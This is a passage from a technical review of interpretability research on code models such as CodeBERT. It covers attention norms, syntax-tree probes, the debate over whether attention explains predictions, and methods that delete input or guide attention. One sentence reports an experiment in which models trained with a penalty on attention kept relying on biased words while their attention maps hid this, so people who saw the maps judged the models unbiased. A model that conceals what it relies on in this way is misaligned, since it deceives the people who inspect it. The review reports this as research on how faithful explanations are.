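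Saad and Sharma made their code public and applied for the conference's "Available" and "Reusable" badges. They say the package contains the programs that prepare the data and extract both kinds of map, along with notebooks and set-up instructions. Their description doesn't explain the rescaling, so settling the question requires reading or running the code.

### Whether special tokens explain the gain

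Wan and colleagues excluded attention to the special tokens. Saad and Sharma don't state whether they did the same for the agreement scores, and this could matter a great deal. Special tokens aren't in the syntax tree, so a strong link to one can't join siblings and always lowers the score. Counting norms would remove many such links, because the vectors of special tokens are short.

A head with 1,000 strong links, of which 400 go to special tokens and 360 join siblings, would score 36%. If counting the norms removed only the 400 links to special tokens, the score would rise to 60%. Excluding the special tokens would have the same effect, so the increase would add no information about the tree beyond what the weights already contain.

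This would explain the whole increase in layer 4 only if about 49% of the strong links by weight went to special tokens, assuming the same head leads on both measures. The share would have to be 46% in layer 5 and 34% in layer 2. These shares aren't implausible, given how much attention special tokens receive in those layers.

However, the same explanation predicts an increase in layers 3 and 7, where special tokens also receive a lot of attention, but the scores there fall slightly. The best score from attention weights, 67.8%, is further evidence against it, because it nearly matches the 67.25% that Wan and colleagues got with special tokens excluded. Saad and Sharma probably excluded them too, although the scores would also be close if this head had few strong links to special tokens.

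### What a norm can add about two tokens

Whether two tokens are siblings depends on both of them, but the norm of the transformed vector depends only on the attended token. In `if x: return y`, the norm for "x" is the same whether "if" or "return" attends to it, so only the attention weight can distinguish the two cases.

Norms can improve the agreement score only by filtering the attended tokens, keeping links to some and dropping links to others. From layer 2 on, a token's vector contains context, so this filtering could depend on the token's place in the tree as well as its type. It still can't pick out one particular partner for the token.

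The filter could raise the score of a head that attends to the next token. Such a head scores 75% on `if x: return y`, because its link from the colon to "return" doesn't join siblings. If the head gives "return" a short transformed vector, the filter removes that link and the score rises to 100%. Since "return" always begins a new statement, it is never a sibling of the token before it, so a head could get this improvement from the token's type alone, without any information about nesting.

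This could explain the 83.4% in layer 2. If the best head there by weight is the next-token head, dropping about three quarters of its wrong links and none of its correct ones would raise its score from 54.8% to 83.4%. The norms would then describe the head's output correctly, since the head would add little where links were dropped. But the score would reflect a fixed position and a preference for certain types of token rather than a representation of the syntax tree.

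On the same assumption, 54.8% is also a rough estimate of what a plain next-token rule would score on these Python functions. Of the layers in the table, 10 and 11 exceed it by both weight and norm, 2, 4 and 5 exceed it only by norm, and 3, 7 and 12 stay below it on both measures. The 76.7% in layer 4 is therefore the most promising result in the paper, unless that layer also has a positional head. Applying Wan and colleagues' variability measure to the head with the highest norm score in each layer could test this.

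A later study of attention weights supports these doubts about thresholds and neighbouring tokens. Anand, Verma and colleagues (2024) found that a cut-off of 0.3 discards more than 99.5% of the weights in code models, and that the heads with the best precision often just attend to the next token. Recall was low, and the combined score for precision and recall was highest with a cut-off of 0.05. They didn't measure norms, so their results don't show how many links the scaled norms would keep.

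### Fairer comparisons and later work

A fair comparison would keep the same number of links under both measures, for example the 5,000 strongest by weight and the 5,000 strongest by scaled norm, and count the siblings in each set. Neither the threshold nor the rescaling would then affect the result. The translation experiment by Kobayashi and colleagues avoided the problem similarly by using only the largest weight or scaled norm for each word.

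The CodeSyntax test by Shen and colleagues also takes the token with the largest value. Running it on CodeBERT with scaled norms would show whether using norms lets the model match the offset rule.

Another useful check would be to replace each norm with the average norm for its token type, so that every comma in a head had the same norm, and so did every "return". If the agreement in layer 2 stayed near 83%, the improvement would come from token types. If it fell back towards 55%, the norms of individual tokens would contain something more specific about the surrounding code.

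Saad and Sharma say that, to their knowledge, their work is the first to emphasise the transformed vectors in a language model of code. They leave other languages, such as JavaScript and Go, and other models to later studies. Their main candidates are GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5, which was trained partly to recognise identifiers and recover hidden ones. They want to see whether such specialised training changes how attention behaves. They contrast this with CodeBERT, which they say had the same training objective as RoBERTa, though CodeBERT was also trained to detect replaced tokens.

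RoBERTa isn't on their list, though it would be the most informative comparison because CodeBERT started from its parameters. If RoBERTa's second layer also reached about 83% on Python, CodeBERT could have inherited the pattern.

No published study seems to have repeated the norm measurements on CodeBERT or extended them to the models that Saad and Sharma proposed. The 83.4% figure therefore rests on a single sample of 5,000 functions in one language.

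## Can the syntax tree be recovered from inside the model?

Researchers can rebuild a large part of a program's syntax tree from CodeBERT's internal numbers, although no single attention head shows it. The best results come from the hidden vectors, which each layer passes to the next. A small probe trained on the layer 5 vectors recovers Python trees with an F1 of 0.75, compared with 0.36 for the vectors before the first layer. The studies below don't test whether CodeBERT uses this information.

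An analysis of single attention heads can miss the syntax tree because the tree's structure can be spread across several heads. One head might link brackets and another might link keywords to their conditions, so each matches the tree poorly even though the layer's output contains most of it. A hidden vector can also encode a property of a single token, such as its nesting depth, that never appears as a link between two tokens.

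### Building a tree without training

Wan and colleagues built trees from CodeBERT with an algorithm that needs no training. It measures how much each token differs from the next one, splits the code where the difference is largest, and then splits each part in the same way until only single tokens remain. For `if x: return y`, the distances might be these (the numbers are invented):

| Neighbouring tokens | Distance |
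|---|---|
| "if" and "x" | 0.4 |
| "x" and the colon | 0.2 |
| the colon and "return" | 0.7 |
| "return" and "y" | 0.3 |

The first split falls between the colon and `return` and produces `if x:` and `return y`. The next split separates `if` from `x` and the colon. The tree correctly groups `return` with `y`, but it groups `x` with the colon, unlike the real tree. The algorithm always splits in two, so it can't represent an if statement with four parts.

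The distance between two tokens can come from their hidden vectors or their attention weights. With attention, it compares where the two tokens attend, not how much they attend to each other. The Hellinger distance, one of the measures, is 0 when two tokens divide their attention identically and 1 when they attend to entirely different tokens. A head that always attends to the next token would therefore make every distance 1, which gives no information about where to split. The agreement score, by contrast, can be high for such a head.

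The table shows the results for Python, with F1 as a percentage.

| Source of the tree | F1 |
|---|---|
| Random splits | 16.9 |
| Always branching left | 18.5 |
| CodeBERT's vectors before the first layer | 19.1 |
| Always branching right | 26.4 |
| CodeBERT, layer 8, average of all heads | 45.4 |
| GraphCodeBERT, layer 8, head 10 | 51.3 |

A tree that always branches right splits off the first token, then the second, and so on. This works fairly well because code often starts a construction with a short keyword and ends it with a long block. CodeBERT's advantage over this rule varies a lot. It scores 70.5 on assignments, where the rule gets 8.3, but only 41.0 on parameter lists, where the rule gets 44.1. When Wan and colleagues added a preference for branching right to the distances, CodeBERT rose to 50.2 and GraphCodeBERT to 54.8, so the attention weights had missed part of this simple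 regularity. (The printed formula for the preference divides by zero at the first gap and favours late splits, so it is probably a misprint.)

CodeBERT's best tree came from averaging a layer's heads rather than from a single head, which suggests that the structure is spread across several heads. The table shows only each model's best result from more than 300 combinations of distance measure, layer and head, but a 19-point lead over the best simple rule is probably too large to come from this selection alone.

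The scores mean little outside this table because of how Wan and colleagues compare two trees. They reduce each internal node to a pair of tokens, choosing a token at random where a branch contains several. In *AST-Probe*, Hernández López, Weyssow and colleagues (2022) object to this randomness and to comparing a full syntax tree with an unlabelled binary tree.

### Measuring tree distance with a trained probe

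In tree induction, attention weights gave better trees than hidden vectors. Hernández López and colleagues suggest this is because hidden vectors contain much information besides syntax, which affects the distances between them. Researchers can instead train a probe, a small model that predicts one property from the hidden vectors, while keeping the parameters of the model under study fixed. The probe can learn to ignore the other information.

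Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, introduced the version that Wan and colleagues use. It learns a matrix $B$ that transforms the vectors so that the squared distance between two tokens matches the number of steps between them in the tree:

$$\lVert B(h_i - h_j) \rVert^2 \approx \text{steps from token } i \text{ to token } j.$$

In the syntax tree of `if x: return y`, "if" and "x" are two steps apart, one up to the if statement and one down. "x" and "return" are four steps apart, because the path also passes through the block and the return statement.

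Squared distances suit this purpose because they can represent any tree exactly. Each branch of the tree gets its own coordinate, which is 1 for a token if the branch lies on the token's path from the root and 0 otherwise. Two tokens then differ by 1 in the coordinate of each branch on the path between them and match in the rest, so their squared distance equals the number of branches on that path.

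Wan and colleagues compared the predicted and real distances by rank correlation. In Python, CodeBERT scored 0.60 before the first layer, 0.69 after layer 1 and 0.85 after layer 5, its best layer. GraphCodeBERT reached 0.86, also after layer 5.

The baseline is the probe's score of 0.60 before the first layer, where a token's vector encodes only its subwords and their positions, and nothing about the surrounding code. The probe can still learn from its own training examples that tokens far apart in the text are usually far apart in the tree, or that certain keywords tend to appear near the top. The evidence about CodeBERT is therefore the rise from 0.60 to 0.85 after layer 5, rather than the 0.85 alone.

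A probe can score highly while relying little on what the model's layers compute. In an extreme example, the probes in *What, Where, and How* (2026) distinguish 24 syntax concepts in Qwen, a recent language model, with at least 97.6% accuracy in every layer, including the earliest. Each concept comes with a keyword, so the probes may only need to recognise that word.

The rise to 0.85 could come from what CodeBERT learned in training, or just from its layers mixing information from different tokens, which would give any probe more information to use. Running the probe on a model with random parameters can distinguish these explanations, because that model mixes information between tokens but has learned nothing. Wan and colleagues don't report this control, but Hernández López and colleagues do.

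### Recovering the whole tree with labels

AST-Probe predicts the complete syntax tree, including the grammatical category of each node. It first turns the tree into a binary one by merging any node that has a single child with that child and adding filler nodes where a node has more than two children. It then describes the binary tree by the gaps between neighbouring tokens. For each gap, it records the height and label of the lowest node that covers both tokens:

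| Gap | Height | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "if" and "x" | 4 | if statement |
| "x" and the colon | 3 | filler |
| the colon and "return" | 2 | filler |
| "return" and "y" | 1 | block and return statement |

Splitting at the greatest height each time, as in tree induction, rebuilds the binary tree. Removing the fillers and separating the merged nodes then restores the original. (A further list holds labels for single tokens, such as a "break" that forms a statement by itself.)

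The probe projects each hidden vector from 768 dimensions down to 128. The squared distance between the projected vectors of two neighbouring tokens predicts the height of the gap, and only the order of the heights has to be right. The probe predicts the label by comparing the difference between the two vectors with one trained vector per label. The projection has about 98,000 parameters, which the team trained on 20,000 functions per language. On the 4,000 test functions, a node counts as correct only if its label, first token and last token are all right.

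The table shows the F1 score in each model's best layer. CodeT5 and CodeBERTa are other models trained on code. The model with random layers keeps CodeBERT's initial vectors but has random parameters in all later layers.

| Model | Python | JavaScript | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT before the first layer | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| CodeBERT with random layers | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| RoBERTa | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
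| CodeBERTa | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| CodeT5 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| CodeBERT | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.82 |

Layers with random weights hardly change the score, so CodeBERT's lead comes from training, not from mixing alone. This is the best evidence so far that the model has learned something about the tree. But RoBERTa, the English model that CodeBERT started from, achieves about four fifths of the improvement in Python, so CodeBERT's training on code may have added only the remaining 0.07.

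The information RoBERTa provides may be fairly simple. A model trained on any text benefits from recording which tokens are close to each other, and a probe could work out much of a tree from a token and its neighbours. Random layers may blur this information, which would make them too weak a baseline. A stricter control would give the probe the initial vectors of several neighbouring tokens. Probes' reliance on shallow cues is a known problem in English too. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that probes can fail on Jabberwocky sentences, which keep English grammar but use invented words.

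Both probes work best on CodeBERT's layer 5. The head with the highest agreement score is in layer 11, so it can't have helped produce the information the probes find in layer 5. A head that matches the tree well may be using structure that earlier layers have already computed.

Hernández López and colleagues also varied the size of the projection from 8 to 512 dimensions. The probe did best with 64 to 128, and they conclude that the models store syntax in a small part of their vectors. The experiment does show that a small part is enough for the probe's best results, but the lower scores at larger sizes partly reflect the probe's design. It can rotate and drop dimensions but can't shrink the irrelevant ones it keeps.

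### Counting clusters instead of training a probe

Anand, Verma and colleagues (2024) reached a more negative conclusion in *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn*. They used DirectProbe, which trains no classifier. Zhou and Srikumar (2021) designed this method, presented in *DirectProbe*, because a probe's result depends on the kind of classifier and even on the training run. In one of their tasks, the same classifier's accuracy varied by as much as 8% between runs.

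DirectProbe starts with every labelled example as its own cluster. It repeatedly merges the two closest clusters with the same label, unless the region spanned by the merged cluster would overlap a cluster with a different label. Suppose examples of label A lie at 1, 2 and 4 on a line, and an example of label B lies at 3. The method merges 1 and 2 but can't add 4, because the stretch from 1 to 4 contains the B. It ends with three clusters for two labels, and no single cut-off separates A from B. If each label forms one cluster, flat boundaries can separate the labels, and Zhou and Srikumar call the encoding linear. To measure accuracy, the method assigns each new example to the nearest cluster.

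Anand and colleagues applied this to pairs of tokens from Python functions. Most of their tests pair a keyword such as "if" or "def" with another token and ask whether the two are siblings or how far apart they are in the tree. Another test asks whether a variable's value comes from a second variable, is the result of a computation with it, or has no connection to it. The results for layer 5 of CodeBERT are as follows:

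| Test | Labels | Clusters | Accuracy for each label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siblings (no, yes) | 2 | 4 | 0.87, 0.94 |
| Data flow (none, comes from, computed from) | 3 | 5 | 0.70, 0.95, 0.94 |
| Tree distance 2 to 6, any second token | 5 | 9 | 0.87, 0.85, 0.74, 0.72, 0.62 |
| Tree distance 2 to 6, second token an identifier | 5 | 5 | 0.86, 0.74, 0.64, 0.68, 0.59 |

Across all their models, they usually found about twice as many clusters as labels. They conclude that the models encode these relations non-linearly and that simple probes are therefore unsuitable. They also consider the accuracy poor for tree distances above 2, especially for identifiers. A function's name is two steps from "def", a parameter is three, and a parameter with a default value is four, so confusing these distances means confusing different kinds of identifier.

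The last row of the table doesn't fit the first conclusion, because it has five clusters for five labels, which is linear by DirectProbe's criterion. That row is also for the layer where the trained probes work best. Extra clusters can also come from a few outliers. In CodeBERT's last layer, the data-flow test produced four clusters for three labels, but one of the four contains a single pair out of 3,600. Zhou and Srikumar mention that users can remove such clusters to allow for noise. Outliers can add many clusters. In Zhou and Srikumar's own results, RoBERTa-large produced 1,487 clusters for 17 parts of speech, although a linear classifier fitted 99.97% of the same data.

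### Two meanings of "linear"

Even without outliers, the extra clusters would not contradict the results of the trained probes. For siblings and data flow, Anand and colleagues join the vectors of the two tokens end to end, so a linear classifier can only add a score for one token to a score for the other. In a function with two if statements, the first "if" is a sibling of the first colon and the second "if" is a sibling of the second colon. The classifier has to give both of these pairs a high total and both crossed pairs a low one. No linear classifier can do this, however clearly the vectors encode the tree, because the two sets of pairs contain the same four tokens and their totals therefore add up to the same number.

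The structural probe avoids this limit because only its first step is linear. It transforms each of the two vectors separately and then computes the squared distance between the results, which can match each "if" with its own colon.

For tree distance, Anand and colleagues subtract one token's vector from the other's. If the structural probe is right, tokens close together in the tree have short difference vectors after the transformation, and tokens far apart have long ones. The long vectors can then surround the short ones like a shell around a ball, and no flat boundary can separate the two. Finding more clusters than labels would therefore be compatible with the structure Wan and colleagues looked for.

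The accuracy figures are also better than the word "poor" suggests. Guessing among five equally common distances would be right 20% of the time, while CodeBERT's lowest score in layer 5 is 59%. A low score could also mean that the vectors contain the information but assigning examples to the nearest cluster is a weak way to read it. However, Anand and colleagues report no scores from before the first layer. A probe that knows only the two words could often guess that "def" and a colon are siblings, so CodeBERT may contribute less to the high accuracy for siblings than it seems.

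### Information that is present and information that the model uses

These tests show what an outside method can extract from CodeBERT. The model might encode the tree as a by-product of predicting masked words and never use it. But a later attention head could use the information, because it also applies linear transformations to two hidden vectors and compares the results by taking the dot product of query and key.

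Hernández López and colleagues note that GraphCodeBERT beats CodeBERT both at recovering trees and on several practical tasks, and they leave a proper study of this relation to later work. In Python, the two models' tree-recovery scores differ by only 0.003, which is too small to support a link.

Anand and colleagues found the opposite relation. In CodeT5's last layer, DirectProbe recognised 86% of sibling pairs made up of a keyword and an identifier. In a version fine-tuned to summarise code, it recognised 75%, although fine-tuning normally improves a model at its task. Anand and colleagues suspect that fine-tuned and larger models rely on shortcuts and memorised code. Alternatively, fine-tuning may preserve what the task needs and neglect the rest. Zhou and Srikumar found that fine-tuning BERT on a labelling task moved the clusters for that task's labels further apart. Summarising code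 may not require exact positions in the syntax tree.

To find out whether CodeBERT uses the tree, researchers would need to change the model's hidden vectors and see how its predictions change. AST-Probe makes this easier because it divides each vector into a 128-dimensional part that holds the syntax and a remainder. Researchers could delete the syntactic part in layer 5, run the remaining layers, and check whether CodeBERT gets worse at predicting masked brackets and keywords. They would also need to delete 128 random dimensions for comparison, because deleting any sixth of a vector could make the predictions worse.

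## Does attention explain a particular prediction?

A high attention weight doesn't by itself show that a token influenced a particular prediction. In models of English, researchers have replaced the weights with very different ones and got almost the same output. Studies of code models have found that attention differs between correct and incorrect predictions, but this evidence is mostly correlational. The experiments that intervene on the model change more than the attention weights.

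*Is Attention Explanation?*, a survey by Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022), distinguishes global explanations, which describe how a model behaves in general, from local ones, which explain a single decision. The finding that a head in layer 11 often links sibling tokens is global. It doesn't tell a programmer why a model flagged one function as buggy, because a head's attention can match the syntax tree in thousands of functions without affecting that decision. The programmer needs a local explanation.

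### Faithful and plausible explanations

Suppose a version of CodeBERT fine-tuned to find bugs flags a function, and a heat map of its attention highlights `<=` in the loop condition `i <= items.length`. The model may have flagged the function because it is long, or because it contains a name that often appears in buggy code. A programmer would still find the heat map convincing, because the loop does read one element too many.

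Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its output. A heat map that highlights an operator can be plausible even if the operator didn't affect the model's decision, but then it isn't faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can't judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because if they understood the model well enough to judge, they wouldn't need the explanation. They also reject human-labelled answers as a standard for faithfulness, since a faithful explanation has to account for the model's mistakes too.

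An explanation can help its users without reflecting the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because the highlights would show them when the model is wrong.

Heat maps also rest on the assumption that each part of the input contributes independently, which is often false for code. In `a != null && a.size() > 0`, the call to `size()` is safe only because the null check comes first. A map with one number per token can't represent this dependence.

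*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gives two checkable conditions for faithfulness. The importance scores must predict, within a stated tolerance, the effect of changing the model or its input, and the changes must be of a kind that the model's training covered. The second condition matters for the experiments below because a model may behave strangely when its weights are shuffled or half of a program's tokens are deleted, for reasons unrelated to the original prediction.

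### Different weights, same prediction

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) began the dispute. It mainly studied recurrent networks, an older design that processes text word by word, here in both directions. The network produces one vector per word, and a single set of attention weights combines these into one vector, which the model uses for its prediction. The tasks were text classification, question answering and deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

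Their first test compared attention with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient of the output and the change in the output when they left the word out. They used Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. For film reviews, τ between attention and gradients was 0.37, meaning they agreed on about 68% of pairs. When the task was to tell baseball posts from hockey posts, τ was only 0.08 to 0.13. In most cases, gradients and the leave-one-out measure agreed with each other more than either did with attention.

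The agreement was much higher, 0.65 to 0.66 for film reviews, in a simpler model that processes each word separately before attention combines them. Jain and Wallace suspect that the recurrent network lowers the agreement because it mixes information from other words into each word's vector. CodeBERT mixes information across tokens in every layer, so the same concern applies, although they didn't test a Transformer.

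The second test changed only the trained network's attention weights. Shuffling them at random often made little difference to the prediction. The test also included a search, for each text, for the weights that differed most from the originals while moving the prediction by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the altered weights emphasised "was", but the model's output was 0.01 in both cases.

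The arithmetic of the last step makes this less surprising. If $s_t$ is the score that the classifier would give to the vector at position $t$ alone, the prediction depends only on the weighted average of these scores:

$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\sum_t \alpha_t s_t\Big),$$

where σ converts a score into a probability. With invented scores for three words, the calculation looks like this:

| Word | Score | Original weight | Altered weight |
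|---|---|---|---|
| "waste" | −4.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| "was" | −4.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| "movie" | −4.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Weighted score | | −4.72 | −4.51 |
| Probability that the review is positive | | 0.009 | 0.011 |

The scores can be this similar because the recurrent network has already passed information from "waste" to its neighbours. The model might therefore depend heavily on "waste" even when nearly all its attention is on "was".

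One exception was the task of recognising diabetes from hospital discharge summaries, where a few words give strong evidence of the disease. When the model predicted diabetes, altering the attention weights did change the output. Jain and Wallace also acknowledge that gradients aren't a ground truth and that a prediction may have several valid explanations.

### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the correlation results but reject the conclusion that Jain and Wallace drew from altered weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace chose new weights for each text independently of those parameters, so they never showed that any trained model would produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that attention offers "an explanation; not *the* explanation",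 and object to the demand for a single one.

"Attention is not not Explanation" describes four tests, all on recurrent networks for classification. The first sets all attention weights equal and retrains the model. This hardly lowered the F1 score for news articles (from 0.964 to 0.960) but clearly lowered it for diabetes (from 0.775 to 0.706). If equal weights work as well as learned ones on a task, the model doesn't need attention for that task, so altering the weights can't show whether attention explains its predictions.

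The second test measured how much attention varies between ordinary training runs, using eight runs that differed only in their random starting point. The weights were similar for short film-review sentences but varied a lot for patients without diabetes, so the altered weights of Jain and Wallace are less remarkable for that group.

For the third test, they built the trained recurrent model's attention weights into a much simpler model that sees each word without its context. If the weights were arbitrary, they shouldn't help the simpler model. For the fourth, they trained a complete adversarial model to match the original's predictions while keeping its attention as different as possible. This was possible. On full film reviews, one such model had quite different weights but an F1 of 0.906, compared with 0.902 for the original. They then gave adversarial weights to the simple model as well.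 The table shows its F1 scores.

| Weights built into the simple model | Diabetes | Anaemia | Review sentences | Full reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights help in every task, while the adversarial ones are worse than equal weights for both kinds of film review. The original weights therefore mark words that are useful for the task. This doesn't establish that the recurrent model relied on those words, because the simple model reaches its answers in its own way.

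The adversarial model is also weaker evidence against attention than it first appears. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that it is a counterexample only if two models with the same predictions must compute them in the same way. Two networks may reach the same predictions through different computations, in which case each network's attention weights could be faithful to its own computation.

Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what someone wants from an explanation. Given their results, attention could be a plausible account of a prediction, but they advise caution to anyone looking for the one faithful account.

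### What later studies added

The result on adversarial models doesn't extend easily to other tasks. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to train such models for question answering and for inference between sentences, but didn't obtain clearly different attention weights.

This fits a pattern in the survey by Bibal and colleagues. Vashishth and colleagues found that attention explains little when a recurrent model classifies a single text. Altering the learned weights made performance significantly worse in tasks with two texts, in translation, and in networks built on self-attention. CodeBERT is built on self-attention, so its weights as a whole probably matter. But not every large weight is important, as the small gradients for BERT's end token show.

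Other work in the survey gives more direct evidence against using attention to explain predictions. Serrano and Smith found that removing the words with the highest attention changed the model's decision less often than removing the words that gradients ranked highest. Pruthi and colleagues trained models, including BERT, on data with a gender bias and penalised attention to words such as pronouns. The models still used those words, but their attention maps no longer highlighted them, and people who saw the maps thought the models were unbiased. CodeBERT was not trained with such a penalty, so the experiment shows that an attention map can hide a word the model depends on, but not how common this is.

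Low correlation between attention weights and gradients now looks like weaker evidence against attention as an explanation than it did in 2019. Neely and colleagues compared attention with several established explanation methods and found only slight agreement among any of them. If the established methods disagree with one another, attention's low correlation with one of them doesn't show that attention is wrong.

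*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (Dangal and Shakya, 2026) describes a more recent experiment on text-generating models. Dangal and Shakya added a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation before the softmax step, in every layer and head. Average attention to these tokens rose by 16 to 24%. Predictions didn't improve in GPT-2 or a small LLaMA model, and a larger LLaMA showed early signs of harm. In a fourth model, gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

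Dangal and Shakya conclude that these tokens contribute through what their hidden vectors contain, not through how much attention they receive. Their intervention tests causation, but it was mild. In one model, the average weight rose only from 0.0113 to 0.0131. They also confirmed the increase only at a distance of five tokens, but measured the effect on predictions at distances of 40 to 90.

Researchers still have no agreed test of faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls this an "open validation problem", because the available tests rest on different assumptions and can give different results. Jacovi and Goldberg's proposal to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree is probably the most useful outcome of the dispute. Attention may be faithful enough for one model and task but not for another, so each use needs its own check. Replacing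 weights with scaled norms removes one known error, the large weights on short vectors, but the result needs the same check.

### Does attention point to the copied token?

In *Explainable AI for Software Engineering*, a master's thesis at the University of Calgary, Haji Mohammadkhani (2023) made such a check for CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT on three tasks in which the model produces text or code: writing documentation, refining code and translating code between programming languages. Haji Mohammadkhani also reviewed 24 earlier papers and found that software researchers had mostly applied explanation methods to older models such as decision trees, and had no standard way to evaluate those methods.

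The test uses tokens that appear in both the input and the output. Suppose the model is translating `count = count + 1;` and has just produced the word `count`. This counts as a hit if any of the three input tokens with the highest attention weights for that word is the same as the output token or similar to it.

This is a sensible check for translation, where a variable usually keeps its name. It is probably less informative for documentation, where a description such as "returns the largest value" may share few words with the code.

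A hit shows that attention points to the place where a programmer would expect the word to come from. This is only a correlation, so it is closer to a test of plausibility than of cause. The model could score a hit but take the name from elsewhere in the function. It could also miss while using the right information, for example by attending to the equals sign after an earlier layer has mixed `count` into that sign's vector. To show that `count` caused the prediction, the experiment would have to replace `count` in the input, or block the attention to it, and see whether the output changes.

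The scores probably don't come from CodeBERT's own 144 heads, either, but from the second network that researchers attach to CodeBERT to generate text. The thesis averages its attention scores over six layers, while CodeBERT has twelve, and it measures attention from each generated token to the input. The results would then describe how the second network attends to CodeBERT's output vectors.

Haji Mohammadkhani also examined cases that should have been easy but that the models handled badly, such as a method that needed no change when translated. The thesis reports that the models attend to different types of token depending on the task, and that poor results are associated with long inputs and with too little attention to the types that matter. It compares the attention scores of the failed cases with those of all cases, which can show only that these patterns occur together with failure,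 although the abstract describes them as causes.

### Deleting parts of the program

Removing tokens and rerunning the model is an intervention, but on the input rather than the attention weights. Zhang and colleagues used the averages reported earlier for words such as "boolean" to shorten programs. Their method, DietCode, keeps the statements and tokens with the highest average attention and deletes others before CodeBERT processes the function. They also tried deleting words at random and by frequency. They report that DietCode performs comparably to the full model in code search and summarization, with about 40% less computation.

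This shows that CodeBERT can do these tasks without the deleted tokens, but the original model may still have used them. The team fine-tuned CodeBERT on the shortened programs, so it could have learned to rely on the remaining tokens. DietCode also scores each token by its average attention over many functions, so the score can't explain why the token mattered in one of them. If `return` has a low average, DietCode scores it as unimportant even in a function whose only statement is a return.

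Rabin, Hellendoorn and Alipour (2021), in *Understanding Neural Code Intelligence through Program Simplification*, examine one prediction at a time without changing the model. Their method removes a piece of the program, runs the model again, and restores the piece if the prediction changes. It repeats this until nothing more can be removed without changing the prediction. They found that the models they tested often relied on a few syntactic features of the input.

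Suppose a model suggests the name `getMax` for a method, and still suggests it after the method is cut down to a few tokens, including a variable called `max`. Those tokens are enough to cause the prediction. Attention weights don't provide this kind of causal evidence. The evidence is incomplete, though, because removing pieces in a different order might leave a different set of tokens that is also enough.

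The remaining fragment usually isn't a valid program, which conflicts with the second condition in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. A model's output for a fragment unlike anything in its training data may be weak evidence of how it handles complete functions. Masking a few tokens instead avoids this problem for CodeBERT, which was trained on masked inputs. An experiment could mask the three tokens that receive the most attention in a function, separately mask three random tokens of the same types, and compare how far the probability of the original prediction falls. If attention is faithful, masking the high-attention tokens should cause a clearly larger drop.

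### Attention in correct and incorrect predictions

Gesi and Ahmed (2024), in *Beyond Self-learned Attention*, compared fine-tuned CodeBERT's attention in correct and incorrect predictions. The detailed results are for a cloze test, in which the model fills in a missing word in Java code. Identifiers, operators and modifiers such as "public" received significantly more attention in correct predictions, and so did method signatures, if-else statements and return statements. Boolean values and while loops showed no clear difference.

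They then divided the test cases by how much attention the model gave to each construction. Accuracy was 84.62% with high attention to the method signature and 74.83% with low attention. For while loops, the largest difference was about 2 points. The paper doesn't explain why both figures for method signatures are well above the 64.57% it reports for the fine-tuned model on the whole cloze test.

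These results are correlations, and function length could account for part of them. According to the paper's summary, seven of the eight token types received more attention in correct predictions. Since the weights sum to 1, either the special tokens lost attention or the correct predictions came from shorter functions, which have higher average weights. If shorter functions are also easier, correct predictions could show higher attention even if that attention didn't help the model. Attention to Booleans showed no clear difference, which doesn't fit this explanation well, though there may be too few Booleans to show one.

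A similar comparison on a language model found almost no difference in average attention between successes and failures. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied instructions not to use a certain word. In the cases where the model was most likely to produce the word, average attention to that word in the instruction was 0.012 when the model obeyed and 0.011 when it failed. Average attention to "Do not" was 0.006 in both.

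Gesi and Ahmed went further and tried to change the attention. Their method, SyntaGuid, adds a second loss during fine-tuning that compares a head's attention table $H$ with a target table $P$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \alpha \sum_{\text{guided heads}} \lVert H - P \rVert.$$

Here α is the strength of the guidance, not an attention weight. If a head's target is identifiers, $P$ has a 1 in every identifier's column and a 0 elsewhere. In `sum = num1 + num2;` each row of the target contains three 1s. A row of attention weights sums to 1, so the closest it can get is one third on each identifier. In effect, the loss trains the head to spread its attention evenly over the identifiers. α falls to zero by the end of fine-tuning.

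As a comparison, they also guided heads towards the special tokens and towards neighbouring tokens.

| Guidance | Cloze test, accuracy (%) | Clone detection, F1 | Translation, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.57 | 0.941 | 59.00 |
| Special and neighbouring tokens | 64.95 | 0.948 | 60.21 |
| Types of token | 65.88 | 0.946 | 60.55 |
| Types of statement | 66.27 | 0.942 | 60.82 |
| Both token and statement types | 67.82 | 0.950 | 61.93 |

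In the cloze test, guidance towards code structure gained 3.25 points and the other kind only 0.38, so the improvement isn't just a side effect of adding any second loss. In clone detection, the two kinds ended up almost level. (The clone figures need some caution. Precision and recall both rise with guidance towards special and neighbouring tokens, which should mean fewer errors, but the paper's count of wrong predictions rises by 831.)

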